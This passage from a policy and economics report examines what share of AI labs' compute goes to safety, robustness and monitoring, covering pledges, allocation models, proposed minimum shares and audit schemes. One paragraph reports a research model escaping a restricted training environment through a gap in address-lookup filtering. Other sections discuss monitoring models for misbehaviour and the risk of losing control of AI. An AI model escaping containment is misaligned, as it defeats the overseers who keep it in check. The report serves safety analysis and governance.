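| 100% | 16.7% |

Monitoring alone would therefore match Anthropic's 6% only if OpenAI monitored about a third of its R&D compute. That is possible, since reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute and consists largely of models generating attempts at tasks. But Anthropic's figure covers all safety work, while OpenAI's covers one measure, which is mainly for detecting misbehaviour by the company's own models rather than attacks by users.

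OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while it strengthened and red-teamed its research systems. When it announced this, some of the work had resumed, but its largest planned run was still on hold. In the meantime, it ran smaller training jobs to test its safeguards. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company moved resources to safety during the pause.

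Two weeks is about 4% of a year, so if the paused training normally took a quarter of OpenAI's R&D compute, the pause affected about 1% of a year's R&D compute. The effect on safety depends on how OpenAI used the chips instead. Running jailbreak searches on all of them for two weeks could have added a great deal to defence compute, while leaving them idle would have added nothing.

Liu reports that people outside the company could not tell what evidence showed that the strengthened systems were safe enough. Liu also reports that some suspected companies could cite safety as the reason for a pause when a training run was really going badly. A published compute allocation would help with neither doubt, since a pause for safety would look the same in it as a pause for a bad run.

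There was also commercial pressure against the pause. Liu cites reports that OpenAI's operating loss grew from $9.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $12.3 billion in the second, while investors wanted faster revenue growth. Overhead that the company can't pass on to customers adds to such losses. This makes it less likely that OpenAI announced the monitoring purely for publicity, but it doesn't show that 20% was the right amount.

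OpenAI paused training again in September. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) links the pause to an incident on 20 September, when a research model got out of a restricted training environment through a gap in the filtering of internet address lookups. The August measures therefore did not prevent another escape. The monitoring may still have been useful, but the escape shows why spending alone is a poor measure of protection.

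### The Superalignment pledge

Earlier, in July 2023, OpenAI promised its Superalignment team a share of a very different total, "20% of the compute we've secured to date", to be used over four years. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team, which had those four years to find ways to control AI systems much more capable than people.

The phrase "to date" limited OpenAI's promise to a fifth of the compute it had secured by July 2023, so the amount promised did not grow with OpenAI's compute in later years. For comparison, 20% of OpenAI's 2024 cloud bill would have been only 8% of its 2025 bill, and the promise was based on a still earlier year, 2023. "Secured" was also ambiguous, since it could mean only the chips OpenAI was already using or also those it had under contract for later.

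The timing was just as unclear. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never explained how it would calculate the 20%. The figure could have meant 20% of the 2023 amount in each of four years, 5% a year, or very little at first and most of it in the last year. The first reading would have given the team four times as much in total as the second.

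According to all of Fortune's sources, the team never received anything close to 20%, and managers repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. Leike had resigned a few days before the report, writing that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". If most of the compute was meant to come in later years, that could excuse a low allocation in the first year, but OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year into the planned four, so it never received a larger allocation.

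Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied to Leike that the company had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, then published a longer defence of OpenAI's approach to safety. Neither reply gave the amount of compute the team had received.

Even if OpenAI had kept the pledge, it would have been an unreliable guide to robustness spending, because the team worked mainly on supervising future models that people could not easily check, rather than on making current chatbots harder to jailbreak. The shortfall is still relevant to any safety share that a company promises in advance, because OpenAI announced the 20% publicly, but outsiders learned how much the team was getting only when people who knew about it talked to a reporter.

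### Counting publications

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not appear to have published a comparable safety share. Meta has reported chip-hours for some of its models, including 39.3 million for the three sizes of Llama 3.1, but has not given a separate figure for safety. Comparisons between companies have therefore relied on indirect evidence, such as how much of their published research concerns safety.

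*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) counts 59 posts on OpenAI's blog from 2016 to 2025, 86 on Anthropic's from 2021 to 2025, and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's publication index, which starts in 2023. A Gemini model used each title to estimate the probability that the publication was about safety, capabilities or something else. The analysis rounded the safety probability to yes or no, then fitted a curve to estimate how the share of each company's publications about safety changed over time.

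Safety's share of publications rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell clearly at Anthropic. The fall contradicts Anthropic's reputation as the company most concerned with safety, but according to the analysis, Anthropic may be doing as much safety research as before while its product and capability teams publish more.

The samples are small. Anthropic's 86 posts over five years average about 17 a year. If half of those 17 concerned safety, the 90% margin of error from chance alone would be about 20 percentage points either way. OpenAI averaged about six posts a year, so its margin is even wider. The fitted curves reduce this problem by combining evidence from neighbouring years, but the companies' confidence intervals still overlap or nearly do.

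Missing publications are a more serious problem. A reader of the analysis pointed out that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on its separate alignment blog, which the count left out. This omission could considerably lower Anthropic's measured safety share, and could produce a false decline if the company moved more of its safety work to that blog. The count also includes a lot of scientific research from Google DeepMind that has little to do with language models, which makes its safety share look low even if safety gets a large part of its language-model research.

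Companies also have good reasons to publish safety research and keep capability research secret, since competitors can use a better training method. Suppose a company has 10 safety projects and 90 capability projects, and publishes all the safety work but only a tenth of the capability work. Safety is then 10% of its projects but 53% of its publications. If the company later becomes more secretive about capabilities, safety's share of its publications will rise without any change in its research.

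The analysis lists treating every publication as equal as its biggest weakness, and proposes using preprints instead of blog posts. Weighting each publication by its number of authors would measure people's effort better, but it still wouldn't measure compute. Canale's $360 study of how safety training scales would count as one safety publication, the same as the image-classifier experiments by Bartoldson and colleagues, which would cost over $20,000 at the chip price and speed assumed earlier.

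## Economic models of how to divide compute

Economists approach the question of how much developers should spend on safety by comparing what one more unit of compute would achieve in each possible use. The amount developers currently spend doesn't answer that question.

### The marginal rule

A developer should keep moving compute into robustness until the last unit moved reduces expected harm by as much as the value it would have added elsewhere. Expected harm is the sum, over all bad outcomes, of the damage each would do times its probability. The rule uses the last unit rather than the average because the first thousand chip-hours of a jailbreak search may prevent a lot of harm and the last thousand almost none.

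Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute to divide between capability and robustness, with diminishing returns to each. Using x units for capability adds $40 million × √x in value, and using s units for robustness prevents $10 million × √s in expected harm.

| Units spent on robustness | Harm prevented per extra unit | Value added per extra unit of capability compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5.0 million | $2.0 million |
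| 5.9 | $2.1 million | $2.1 million |
| 20 | $1.1 million | $2.2 million |

With square-root returns, the best shares of compute are proportional to the squares of the coefficients. Here the coefficient for robustness is 10 and the other is 40, so the shares are in the ratio 1 to 16 and the best share for robustness is 5.9%. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, proves the same rule for three uses. If the coefficients for capability, safety and customers are in the ratio 2:1:1, capability gets two thirds of the compute and the others get a sixth each.

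Because of the squares, the best share is very sensitive to the estimate of harm. If robustness compute prevented twice as much harm, the best share would be 20%, and if it prevented half as much, 1.5%. A developer that cared only about profit would also choose 1.5% if it bore half the harm and the public bore the rest. Small errors in the share itself matter much less, since any share between 3% and 10% gives a total benefit within 0.3% of the maximum.

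### Research, safety and customers

Gan's main model has a single laboratory whose compute doubles every six months. At full speed, the laboratory puts 50% of its compute into capability research, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers. In 18 months its AI goes from automating programming to outperforming the top human experts. The catastrophe in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI, so its safety research covers much more than robustness to jailbreaks. The 5% of all compute that goes to safety research equals 9% of the compute for the two kinds of research, compared with Anthropic's estimate of 6% for one week in July.

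The probability of catastrophe is

P = 1 − e^(−H)

where H, the cumulative hazard, adds up the risk in each month:

monthly risk = (h + k × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

Here h is the risk from running AI of a given capability for a month, k is the risk from each step to a higher capability, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Raising S by 0.69 halves all later risk. Slower progress gives S more time to grow before dangerous capabilities arrive, but it also exposes the laboratory to h for more months.

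Gan assumes that half of the safety learning at full speed would happen without dedicated compute, for example from watching how released models behave. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share. Doubling the share from 5% to 10% therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

A regulator can move compute into safety, subject to two limits. No level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival could overtake the laboratory. Customers may lose at most a set amount of service, which in the main results is 11.5% of what they would have received over the 18 months. If safety takes a constant share of extra compute, all of it from customers, the limit on lost service allows safety's share to rise from 5% to 14.8% and customers' share to fall from 45% to 35.2%.

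### Who should give up the compute

Taking compute from capability research removes 25% more hazard than taking the same amount from customers, because safety researchers gain time as well as chips. But it also delays better models, and each percentage point taken postpones the end of the 18-month period by 0.11 months. Gan assumes that capability research stops when the period ends, which frees its compute. If customers can use that compute immediately, they lose a lot from the delay.

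| Source of extra safety compute | Customers' share of compute afterwards | Service lost per percentage point (index) | Hazard removed per unit of service lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | Any | 0.39 | 0.084 |
| Capability research | 95% | 0.66 | 0.062 |
| Capability research | 45% | 0.37 | 0.111 |

If customers could use more than 63.5% of compute afterwards, taking extra safety compute from them sacrifices less than taking it from capability research. Below that threshold, capability research should contribute too.

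Plausible changes in the assumptions reverse this result. If capability research starts with more than 64% of compute, it is the better source of extra safety compute no matter how much customers could use later, because losing one percentage point from a large share slows progress less. According to Gan, Anthropic's stock-market filing implies that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. Gan concludes that extra safety compute should come from capability research. However, the 73% includes free users and the company's own use of its models, so the research share could be below 64%. The corresponding figure for 2025 was 62%.

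How the value of customer services grows with compute matters just as much. Gan assumes that it grows with the square root of the compute customers get. With the fourth root, the threshold rises to 240%, so capability research should always give up some compute. With a power of three quarters, the threshold falls to 43%, and all the extra safety compute should come from customer services in both cases in the table. A larger service budget also favours taking compute from capability research, since each further cut hurts customers more than the last.

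### Spending early

Safety knowledge reduces only the risk that comes after it, so it is more useful the earlier it is gained. Diverting compute from customers also hurts them less early on, when the laboratory has fewer chips and weaker models to serve them with. Gan therefore finds that the ratio of safety compute to customer compute should start high and then fall. The last two rows of the table use the same service budget and do not delay any capability.

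| Safety's share of compute | Catastrophe probability, high-risk case | Catastrophe probability, low-risk case |
|---|---|---|
| 5% throughout | 75% | 25% |
| 14.8% throughout | 58% | 16% |
| More than a third at first, back to 5% halfway to the final capability level | 51% | 14% |

These probabilities follow from the calibration and are not forecasts. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan added 25% as a lower case. The two falls also reflect a single result, because Gan scales the hazard down by the same factor everywhere in the low-risk case. The early spending therefore cuts H by just under half in both cases, from 1.39 to 0.71 and from 0.29 to 0.15.

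The size of that cut depends on how productive safety research is, which Gan did not measure. Gan chose a productivity that would make a 12-month pause at the start lower the probability from 75% to 40%, based on another judgement in the same worked example. With that productivity, early spending would bring the probability to 51%. The figure would be 43% if the pause lowered the probability to 30%, and 58% if the pause lowered it only to 50%.

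The model also assumes that the danger ends after the 18 months. If the monthly risk instead continued from its final level and declined only as safety knowledge grew, a constant safety share of 14.5% would result in a 99% probability of catastrophe.

Even the advice to spend early does not hold in every model. Gan notes that some earlier growth models shift resources towards safety later, as society gets richer and values extra consumption less. Gan's regulator, by contrast, gives customer services the same weight at every date. Safety learning in Gan's model also depends on the share of compute devoted to it, not the amount, so waiting for more chips brings no advantage. If learning grew with the square root of the amount, growth in compute would no longer be a reason to spend early, though the other reasons would remain.

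### Committing before the answers are known

A regulator may have to set a share before knowing how well safety research works. Gan studied this problem with 13 versions of the model, which vary how productive safety research is, whether its findings still apply to stronger models and whether the danger continues afterwards. For each version, Gan compared a constant share chosen in advance with the best constant share if the regulator knew that version was true.

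In the ten versions where safety work does not advance capability, committing early raises the probability of catastrophe by at most 0.15 percentage points with the 11.5% budget. In the other three, the increase can be as much as 5.9 points. Safety work speeds up capability research in those versions, so a larger safety share causes less delay and harms customers less. An informed regulator would therefore choose a larger share.

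The loss is small only compared with other constant shares. Any constant share still gives up the benefit of spending early, which is nearly seven points in the high-risk case. The risk can also be high even when the loss is small. If productivity is a quarter of what was assumed and the hazards are unchanged, the chosen share is the best constant one but still leaves a 97% probability of catastrophe.

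### Competition and the price of compute

Gan's laboratory has no commercial aims of its own, and its rivals appear only as a deadline. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model several firms racing to develop AI. Each buys compute and divides it between performance, which raises its chance of winning, and safety, which lowers the risk of a disaster that hurts everyone. A firm's performance p and safety s are

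p = B × (performance compute)^β

s = A × (safety compute)^α / p^θ

Safety, s, is the odds against the firm causing a disaster, so s = 9 means a 90% chance that it doesn't cause one. A and B are constants, α and β determine how quickly safety and performance grow with compute, and θ is how much harder safety becomes to achieve as performance rises.

For identical firms, more expensive compute raises safety if and only if θ is greater than α/β. If a firm multiplies the compute it puts into each use by c, its safety changes by a factor of c^(α − θβ). With α and β both at 0.5, the threshold for θ is 1. At θ = 1.5, if a firm buys four times as much compute and divides it the same way, its odds of avoiding a disaster fall from 9 to 6.4, or from a 90% chance to 86%, so making compute more expensive would increase safety. At θ = 0.5, the same purchase raises the chance to 93%, so making compute more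 expensive would reduce safety.

The condition is in effect about whether a firm has to raise its safety share as it grows just to stay equally safe. Canale's exponents for small spam classifiers suggest that it does not, at least against a fixed attack. If so, cheap compute would be good for safety. The question is still open for larger models and other risks.

Competition pushes each firm to move compute from safety to performance, since the winner keeps the whole prize but shares the damage from a disaster. Jensen's summary of the work, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, explains that safety tends to be low when firms are evenly matched and can be especially low when one has a small lead, because the others may cut safety to catch up. A firm with an overwhelming lead can put more compute into safety.

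Subsidies can therefore increase the total risk, because cheap compute for a somewhat more careful firm may push its rivals to take more risks. A very large subsidy to one firm can make disaster as unlikely as the subsidiser wants, but only by making the race hopeless for everyone else. According to the summary, changing prices alone is not a very promising way to improve safety, and discounts for firms that pass a safety audit would probably work better.

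Jensen and colleagues solved the model numerically for many parameter values and reported the patterns that held for all of them, but they did not prove these results. The model also has only one round, so firms can't react to each other's progress or build up safety knowledge as the laboratory in Gan's model does.

### How much a society should pay

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies the marginal rule to a whole economy. People give up some consumption now to lower a one-time risk that AI kills everyone. At the best level of spending,

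share / (1 − share) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

where the share is a fraction of GDP. For a rough lower bound, Jones takes an effectiveness of 0.01, meaning that 1% more spending lowers the risk by 0.01% of its current level. The risk is 1%. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, or 180 times yearly consumption per person. The product is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%.

The full model gives much larger numbers. In the baseline, spending can remove at most half of the 1% risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it, leaving 0.75%. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending and the value of life. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations. Reducing the effectiveness of spending to a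 fifth of its baseline value is enough to make the best amount zero.

More effective safety work doesn't always justify a larger budget. In Jones's model, if spending a year's GDP on safety would remove 20% of the removable risk, the justified budget is 7.2% of GDP. The budget rises to 15.8% if that spending would remove 50%, but falls to 12.5% if it would remove 80%, because less money is then enough to remove most of that risk.

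All these figures leave out future generations. When Jones adds a future population the size of today's and values each life at twice the remaining life of an average American, the baseline rises from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. A later extension of the model estimates altruism from what countries spend on saving lives through foreign aid. This altruism is modest, but it raises the lower bound from 1.8% to about 4% of GDP because lowering the risk from AI protects everyone.

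None of these percentages is a share of compute. One per cent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to Stanford GSB (2026), Jones's business school. That is almost eight times Anthropic's yearly compute bill at its late-2026 rate. The model supports spending far more on AI safety in general, but it gives no reason to prefer 5% of a laboratory's chips over 20%.

Lashkari's *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* questions whether safety spending can be separated from the pace of AI development, since most proposals for reducing the risk also affect development. Jones treats AI's progress as fixed and asks only how much to spend on safety. That assumption matters because Gan finds that slowing capability research can itself make safety work more effective.

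Economic models disagree even more about how much risk is worth taking to get advanced AI at all. In earlier work, Jones found that people would accept a one-time 33% chance of extinction in return for 10% yearly growth if extra income loses value slowly, but only a chance of 2% or less if it loses value faster. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, put the limit for an immediate one-off risk at 0.28%, less than a hundredth of Jones's highest figure.

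Jones asks whether governments should tax AI chips and spend the money on safety research. In Jensen and colleagues' model, the tax alone would make identical firms less safe if θ is below α/β, so the policy would then improve safety only if the research more than offset that effect.

### Expensive safeguards for a few actions

A common objection to costly safety measures, that a firm using them will lose to cheaper rivals, is weaker if the firm needs them for only a few actions. If a safeguard multiplies the compute for an action by m, and a fraction f of otherwise similar actions need it, total compute rises by f × (m − 1). If 0.1% of actions use 100 times as much compute, the total rises by 0.001 × 99, or about 10%. A firm might, for example, use a slower and more heavily tested model to change a bank's payment system but not to draft an email.

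The firm has to identify the risky actions first. If its screening also flags 1% of the harmless ones, about 1.1% of all actions get the extra protection, and the added compute rises from 10% to 109%. Dangerous requests that attackers have disguised may get no extra protection. The calculation also fits checks on a running model better than it fits adversarial training, which changes the one model that handles every request.

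### What no one has measured

The most important missing number is how much risk a unit of safety compute removes. Jones has to assume it, Gan infers it from a judgement about a hypothetical pause, and Jensen and colleagues leave it as a parameter. It can affect where safety compute should come from as well as how much to spend. If safety research were less than about 16% as productive as Gan assumes, taking compute from capability research would remove less risk than taking it from customers, because the extra months of exposure would outweigh the extra learning.

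Robustness experiments measure something narrower than harm prevented, such as how much harder a certain attack becomes after a given amount of training. To estimate harm prevented from these results, a developer would need to know how many attackers would give up, how many would switch to another model, and how much damage the rest would do. Gan's model would also need data on how much additional compute customers could use and how often safety work advances capability.

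A developer could measure how quickly returns diminish by training several copies of a model with different amounts of defence compute and giving red teams the same amount of time to attack each copy. This would not measure the value of preventing a jailbreak.

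## Whether laboratories or governments should set a minimum share

Nobody has measured how much harm a unit of safety compute prevents, but several groups have proposed shares for laboratories to adopt or governments to require. Some proposals set a minimum for safety and others a maximum for capability research, and the shares are fractions of different totals.

### The proposals

In *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress*, a 2024 article in Science, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI R&D budgets to safety and ethical use. Robustness is only one of the research problems they list. A budget also includes salaries, so a company could reach a third by hiring people for this work, without reallocating any compute.

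In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind Gan's worked example, proposed minimum shares of compute as a way of pacing AI, which means deliberately delaying when AI of a given capability is developed. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the US government require each leading company to use, for example, at least 70% of its compute to serve customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes. That would leave at most 5% for everything else, including all capability research. The government would measure how fast models were improving and adjust the minimums.

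In November, Dean and Larsen, from the same group, proposed a maximum for capability research instead. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would add a year before AI research by AI becomes explosively fast. They think a year is too short to prevent AI from taking over, but would use the time to prepare a more durable policy. Their worked example uses a 20% cap, and all its figures are invented.

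| Use of compute | Before the cap | After the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research, including customer conversations used for training | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% |
| Other R&D, including safety research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

In this example, classifiers and customers both get almost three times as much compute, so each conversation gets about as much screening as before. The cap also sets no minimum for safety, so a company could comply by giving all the freed compute to customers.

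A cap on the share of compute that goes to capability research still lets the amount grow. If a company cuts that share from 66% to 15% while its total compute grows fourfold a year, as Anthropic's compute spending does, capability research will be back to its original amount of compute in about 13 months.

In the LessWrong forum post *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ptd (2026) asks for less. The post proposes that companies commit to devoting 25% of compute to safety by the time their models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and more after that. The ECI combines results from many benchmarks into one number. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 169.

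The 25% comes from nuclear power, where ptd puts safety at 20 to 30% of a plant's capital costs. The score of 205 comes from comparing Chernobyl with the most damaging AI attack so far, a 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Chernobyl did about $700 billion of damage. The hack did about $3 billion to $6 billion, at a time when Astra was the strongest public model. If the danger doubles every five points on the index, reaching $700 billion takes about seven doublings, or 35 points more than Astra.

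ptd calls this calculation heavily simplified and values the commitment mainly as a precedent. The nuclear comparison is also weak support for a spending rule. Nuclear regulators mostly set requirements for the plant itself, such as backup cooling, and the 20 to 30% is what it costs to meet them.

The table applies each proposal to the hypothetical developer with 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP of compute in all, half of it for R&D.

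| Proposal | Share | Total | Amount for the hypothetical developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio, Hinton and colleagues | At least a third for safety and ethics | AI R&D budget | 3.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, if the rule applied to compute |
| Lifland and colleagues | At least 25% for published safety research | All compute | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Dean and Larsen | At most 15% or 20% for capability research | All compute | No minimum for safety |
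| ptd | 25% for safety at a score of 205 | Not named in the headline demand | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, if the total is all compute |

This developer uses 10²⁴ FLOP for safety training, so the proposed minimums are 330 to 500 times that amount. But none of the proposals reserves any compute for robustness. A company could use the whole minimum to study how models represent information internally, and its chatbot would be as easy to jailbreak as before.

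### What laws and official texts require

The main official texts set no minimum share. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them against attacks. Companies can show that they comply by following the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Its signatories promise the staff who manage the most serious risks "appropriate" resources, including compute, which could mean a share of 1% or 30%.

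The same code is more specific about results. Signatories promise safety measures robust enough to withstand jailbreaks and attempts to remove them by fine-tuning. This promise addresses robustness more directly than any of the proposed shares, but the code doesn't specify how many attempts or how much attack compute the measures must withstand.

In *Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework*, its June recommendations to governments, Anthropic (2026) recommends that large developers test their models for four kinds of catastrophic risk, publish a risk report at least every six months, and let an independent evaluator review their safeguards. It does not propose a minimum share of compute for safety. Under one option in the framework, a government agency could fine a developer or block its next models if its released models pose a significant risk of catastrophe despite their safeguards. A chatbot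 that gave bioweapons advice after a simple jailbreak could fail such a review even if its developer had spent heavily on safety.

Three major proposals were pending in the US Congress in early December 2026. Each would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. None of these provisions would require companies to devote a minimum share of training compute to robustness.

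Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, takes a similar approach in the principles for legislation he published in November. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists them as risk assessment, testing and auditing, evaluators with employee-like access, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing.

Leicht (2026) warns in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that pacing has no agreed definition, and that policymakers will adopt a flawed version if no better one is ready. A round number such as 25% is a likely candidate because it is easy to put into a bill at short notice.

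### The case for a fixed share

Outsiders can compare the share of compute a company spends on robustness with last year's share or a rival's, even though they can't see how much harm its safety work prevents. An auditor can also check compute more easily than most other research inputs, because every job runs on chips that the company already has to account for.

A minimum share could also protect safety work from competition. A laboratory that moves a tenth of its compute from capability to safety falls behind rivals that don't, which is the central problem in Jensen and colleagues' model of the race to develop AI. If a rule makes every laboratory move the same share, their relative positions barely change.

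Inside a company, a safety team competes for chips with teams that have a product to launch. OpenAI's Superalignment team lost out in this way despite a public pledge of 20% of compute. A minimum share helps such a team only if the company defines precisely what it is a share of and someone outside the company checks that it is met.

Laboratories or governments may not need to wait for better evidence before setting a fixed share. In Gan's model, committing to a constant share before knowing how well safety research works has little downside, unless the safety work also advances capability.

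A voluntary commitment is the quickest way to start, since a laboratory can announce one without waiting for a law. But it doesn't protect the laboratory against rivals that refuse to join, and the least careful companies have the least reason to join. A government can bind every company in its jurisdiction. Lifland and colleagues think the US could require pacing today with little setup, though preparation would make it cheaper and more effective. But a legal minimum is harder to correct than a voluntary one if it turns out too high or too low, and it doesn't reach developers abroad.

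### Objections and replies

The most basic objection to a minimum share is that it measures the compute used rather than the results. A developer could use its whole share on training against a weak attack, and in Canale's reanalysis such training never brought the classifiers up to the target against a stronger attack. Supporters can reply that some results are impossible to measure. No existing test can show that a model much more capable than its overseers isn't deceiving them, so the effort put into the problem may be the best thing to regulate. This reply is much weaker for jailbreaks, because red teams can measure how hard they are to find.

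Companies could also relabel their work, as the hypothetical developer could with its work on reward signals. Lifland and colleagues would avoid arguments over labels by requiring companies to publish all the code and results from their safety compute, with limited exceptions. A company that used this compute to improve its models would have to share the improvements with its competitors.

Compulsory publication is a poor fit for robustness work, though, because a jailbreak search mainly produces working jailbreaks, and publishing them would help attackers. Most robustness work would therefore need one of the exceptions, which would reopen the argument over labels. Anthropic proposes legal protection for developers that share jailbreak data with each other and with the government. Work that a company discloses this way could count toward the minimum, which would allow some outside scrutiny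 without publishing the attacks.

Some work that a company honestly labels as safety, such as building a better refusal grader, also advances capability. Dean and Larsen count all such work as capability research, which makes cheating harder but gives developers less reason to do the work. Under a 15% cap, the grader would compete with pretraining for compute. Searching for jailbreaks is easier to classify, because a list of successful attacks does little to improve a model's programming or mathematics.

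Talent and ideas may be scarcer than compute. A quarter of OpenAI's 2025 cloud bill is about $4.1 billion, which would pay for about 2,900 jailbreak searches like the one OpenAI ran on GPT-5.6. The company probably had too few researchers or good experiments to use that much compute well at short notice. A minimum share that rises over several years would give it time to hire. AI agents may also ease the shortage. They have already found training methods that reduce known failures, and automated searches for jailbreaks need far fewer people than searches by hand.

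Even with enough ideas, extra defence compute brings diminishing returns. If the offence-defence slope of 0.5 from the earlier illustration held for chatbots, 2,900 times as much defence compute would multiply the compute attackers need by only 54.

A fixed share also does not adjust for differences in model size or improvements in method. In Canale's measurements, the required share fell with model size for some behaviours but showed no clear trend for others. Better methods can reduce the compute needed even faster, as Anthropic's probe-based safeguard did. A company that adopted it would report a lower safety share, and to meet a minimum it might have to use the saved compute for something less useful or keep the old classifiers.

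Regulators could revise the share to reduce this problem. Lifland and colleagues would adjust their minimums as they measured capabilities, and ptd's share rises with the capability score. But both proposals base the share on how capable models are, not on how much compute their defences need. To base it on robustness, regulators would need red-team results, and if those results were reliable, they could require a certain level of resistance to attack directly.

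Small developers would find it harder to meet a uniform share in a useful way. Some defences, such as data filters, take a larger share of a small model's training compute than of a large one's. Logging and audits also cost small companies relatively more. Proponents usually respond by exempting small companies. Anthropic's framework, for example, covers only developers that use more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI R&D.

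An exemption based on money could let a company with modest sales release a dangerous open-weight model without falling under the rule. The harm a jailbroken model can do depends on its capabilities, not on its developer's revenue. Anthropic suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make more sense, since dangerous models may come to need less compute.

### How auditors would check the compute

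A minimum or a cap works only if outsiders can verify compliance. Dean and Larsen propose "verified compute allocation disclosures", which a company would produce and an outside auditor would check.

1. **Logging.** The company records every job on its chips in a database, with the chip type, the chip-hours and the time. For research jobs, it also records the owner, the code and data, and any further jobs they start. For jobs that run a finished model, it records the model, the account and the number of tokens, and keeps the conversation unless the customer's contract forbids it.
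2. **Classification.** The company converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100. AI and human reviewers then sort the jobs into capability work and other work, and the company estimates how much compute sat idle.
3. **Publication.** The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods, its conversion rates, an estimate of the error and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It also describes a random sample of, for example, 30 projects that it counted as non-capability work.

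A jailbreak search would appear in the database as jobs in which one internal model attacks another. If the search used 10,000 chip-hours on chips that each count as 2.5 H100s, it would add 25,000 H100-hours to the total. The reviewers would then have to decide whether the attacks served only to make the model more robust or also to make it more capable.

The random sample of 30 projects can reveal even small amounts of mislabelling. If the company draws projects in proportion to their compute and 5% of the supposed non-capability compute is capability work, there is a 79% chance that the sample includes at least one mislabelled project. If only 1% is mislabelled, the chance is 26% for one disclosure but nearly 100% over a year of fortnightly disclosures. It is optimistic, however, to assume that readers can recognise a mislabelled project from the company's own description.

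Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the figures in documents where false statements carry penalties. They would start with the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires and move later to financial reports or another channel with real liability. The penalties would encourage executives to check the figures carefully before signing them.

Lifland (2026) explains in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that the auditor has to establish both that the compute it can see matches the company's account and that the company has no other compute. A company might, for example, run capability experiments on rented chips that never appear in its database.

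A company with hidden compute can evade even rules that don't mention compute. If a law required monitoring of every AI agent, for example, the company could switch the monitoring off on chips that nobody inspects. Lifland therefore considers verified disclosure necessary for nearly every form of pacing short of shutting down the chips.

### Deciding what counts as capability work

The classification step needs a definition of capability work that remains effective when companies have money at stake. Westover and Sheffield set three aims for such a definition. Restricting capability work should slow AI progress substantially, the restriction should still do so if companies reorganise or redescribe their activities to avoid the label, and the definition should be simple enough for reasonable experts to agree on most cases.

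Westover and Sheffield's definition of capability work excludes narrow safety work and narrow product development. Counting everything an AI company does as capability work would meet all three aims, but they reject this because they want companies to be able to use the rest of their compute for safety and for customers. Serving customers also spreads power and information about what models can do.

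They count doubtful cases as capability work and ignore activities that use little compute. They would ignore a manual search for jailbreaks, but not necessarily an automated one.

Westover and Sheffield suggest dropping the exceptions for narrow safety work or narrow product development if their definition proves too hard to apply. That would simplify audits but could make models less robust. Without the exception for safety, every chip-hour spent searching for jailbreaks would count against the capability cap, so a developer could release a better model sooner by searching less.

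### How much error an audit can tolerate

Dean and Larsen don't think the basic procedure is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under great pressure to evade it. They estimate that with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6% even under that pressure. They think the two most likely ways to evade the procedure without lying outright are using other companies' compute and misclassifying capability work.

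If the 6% means six percentage points of a company's compute, a company that reported using 15% for capability research could be using 21%, which is 40% more than a 15% cap allows. A company that reported using 25% for safety could be using 19%. Errors of this size would weaken either rule, but both would still change the allocation a great deal.

The same margin of error would make it impossible to verify a share for robustness alone. OpenAI's search for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 cost about 0.01% of its 2025 compute bill, and the margin of error is hundreds of times larger. An auditor could still check the logs of that search, which would be much less to verify than the company's total compute. A rule on robustness compute would therefore work better if it set a minimum number of chip-hours for each model, with the logs as evidence, than if it set a share of the company's total.

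### Requiring resistance to attack

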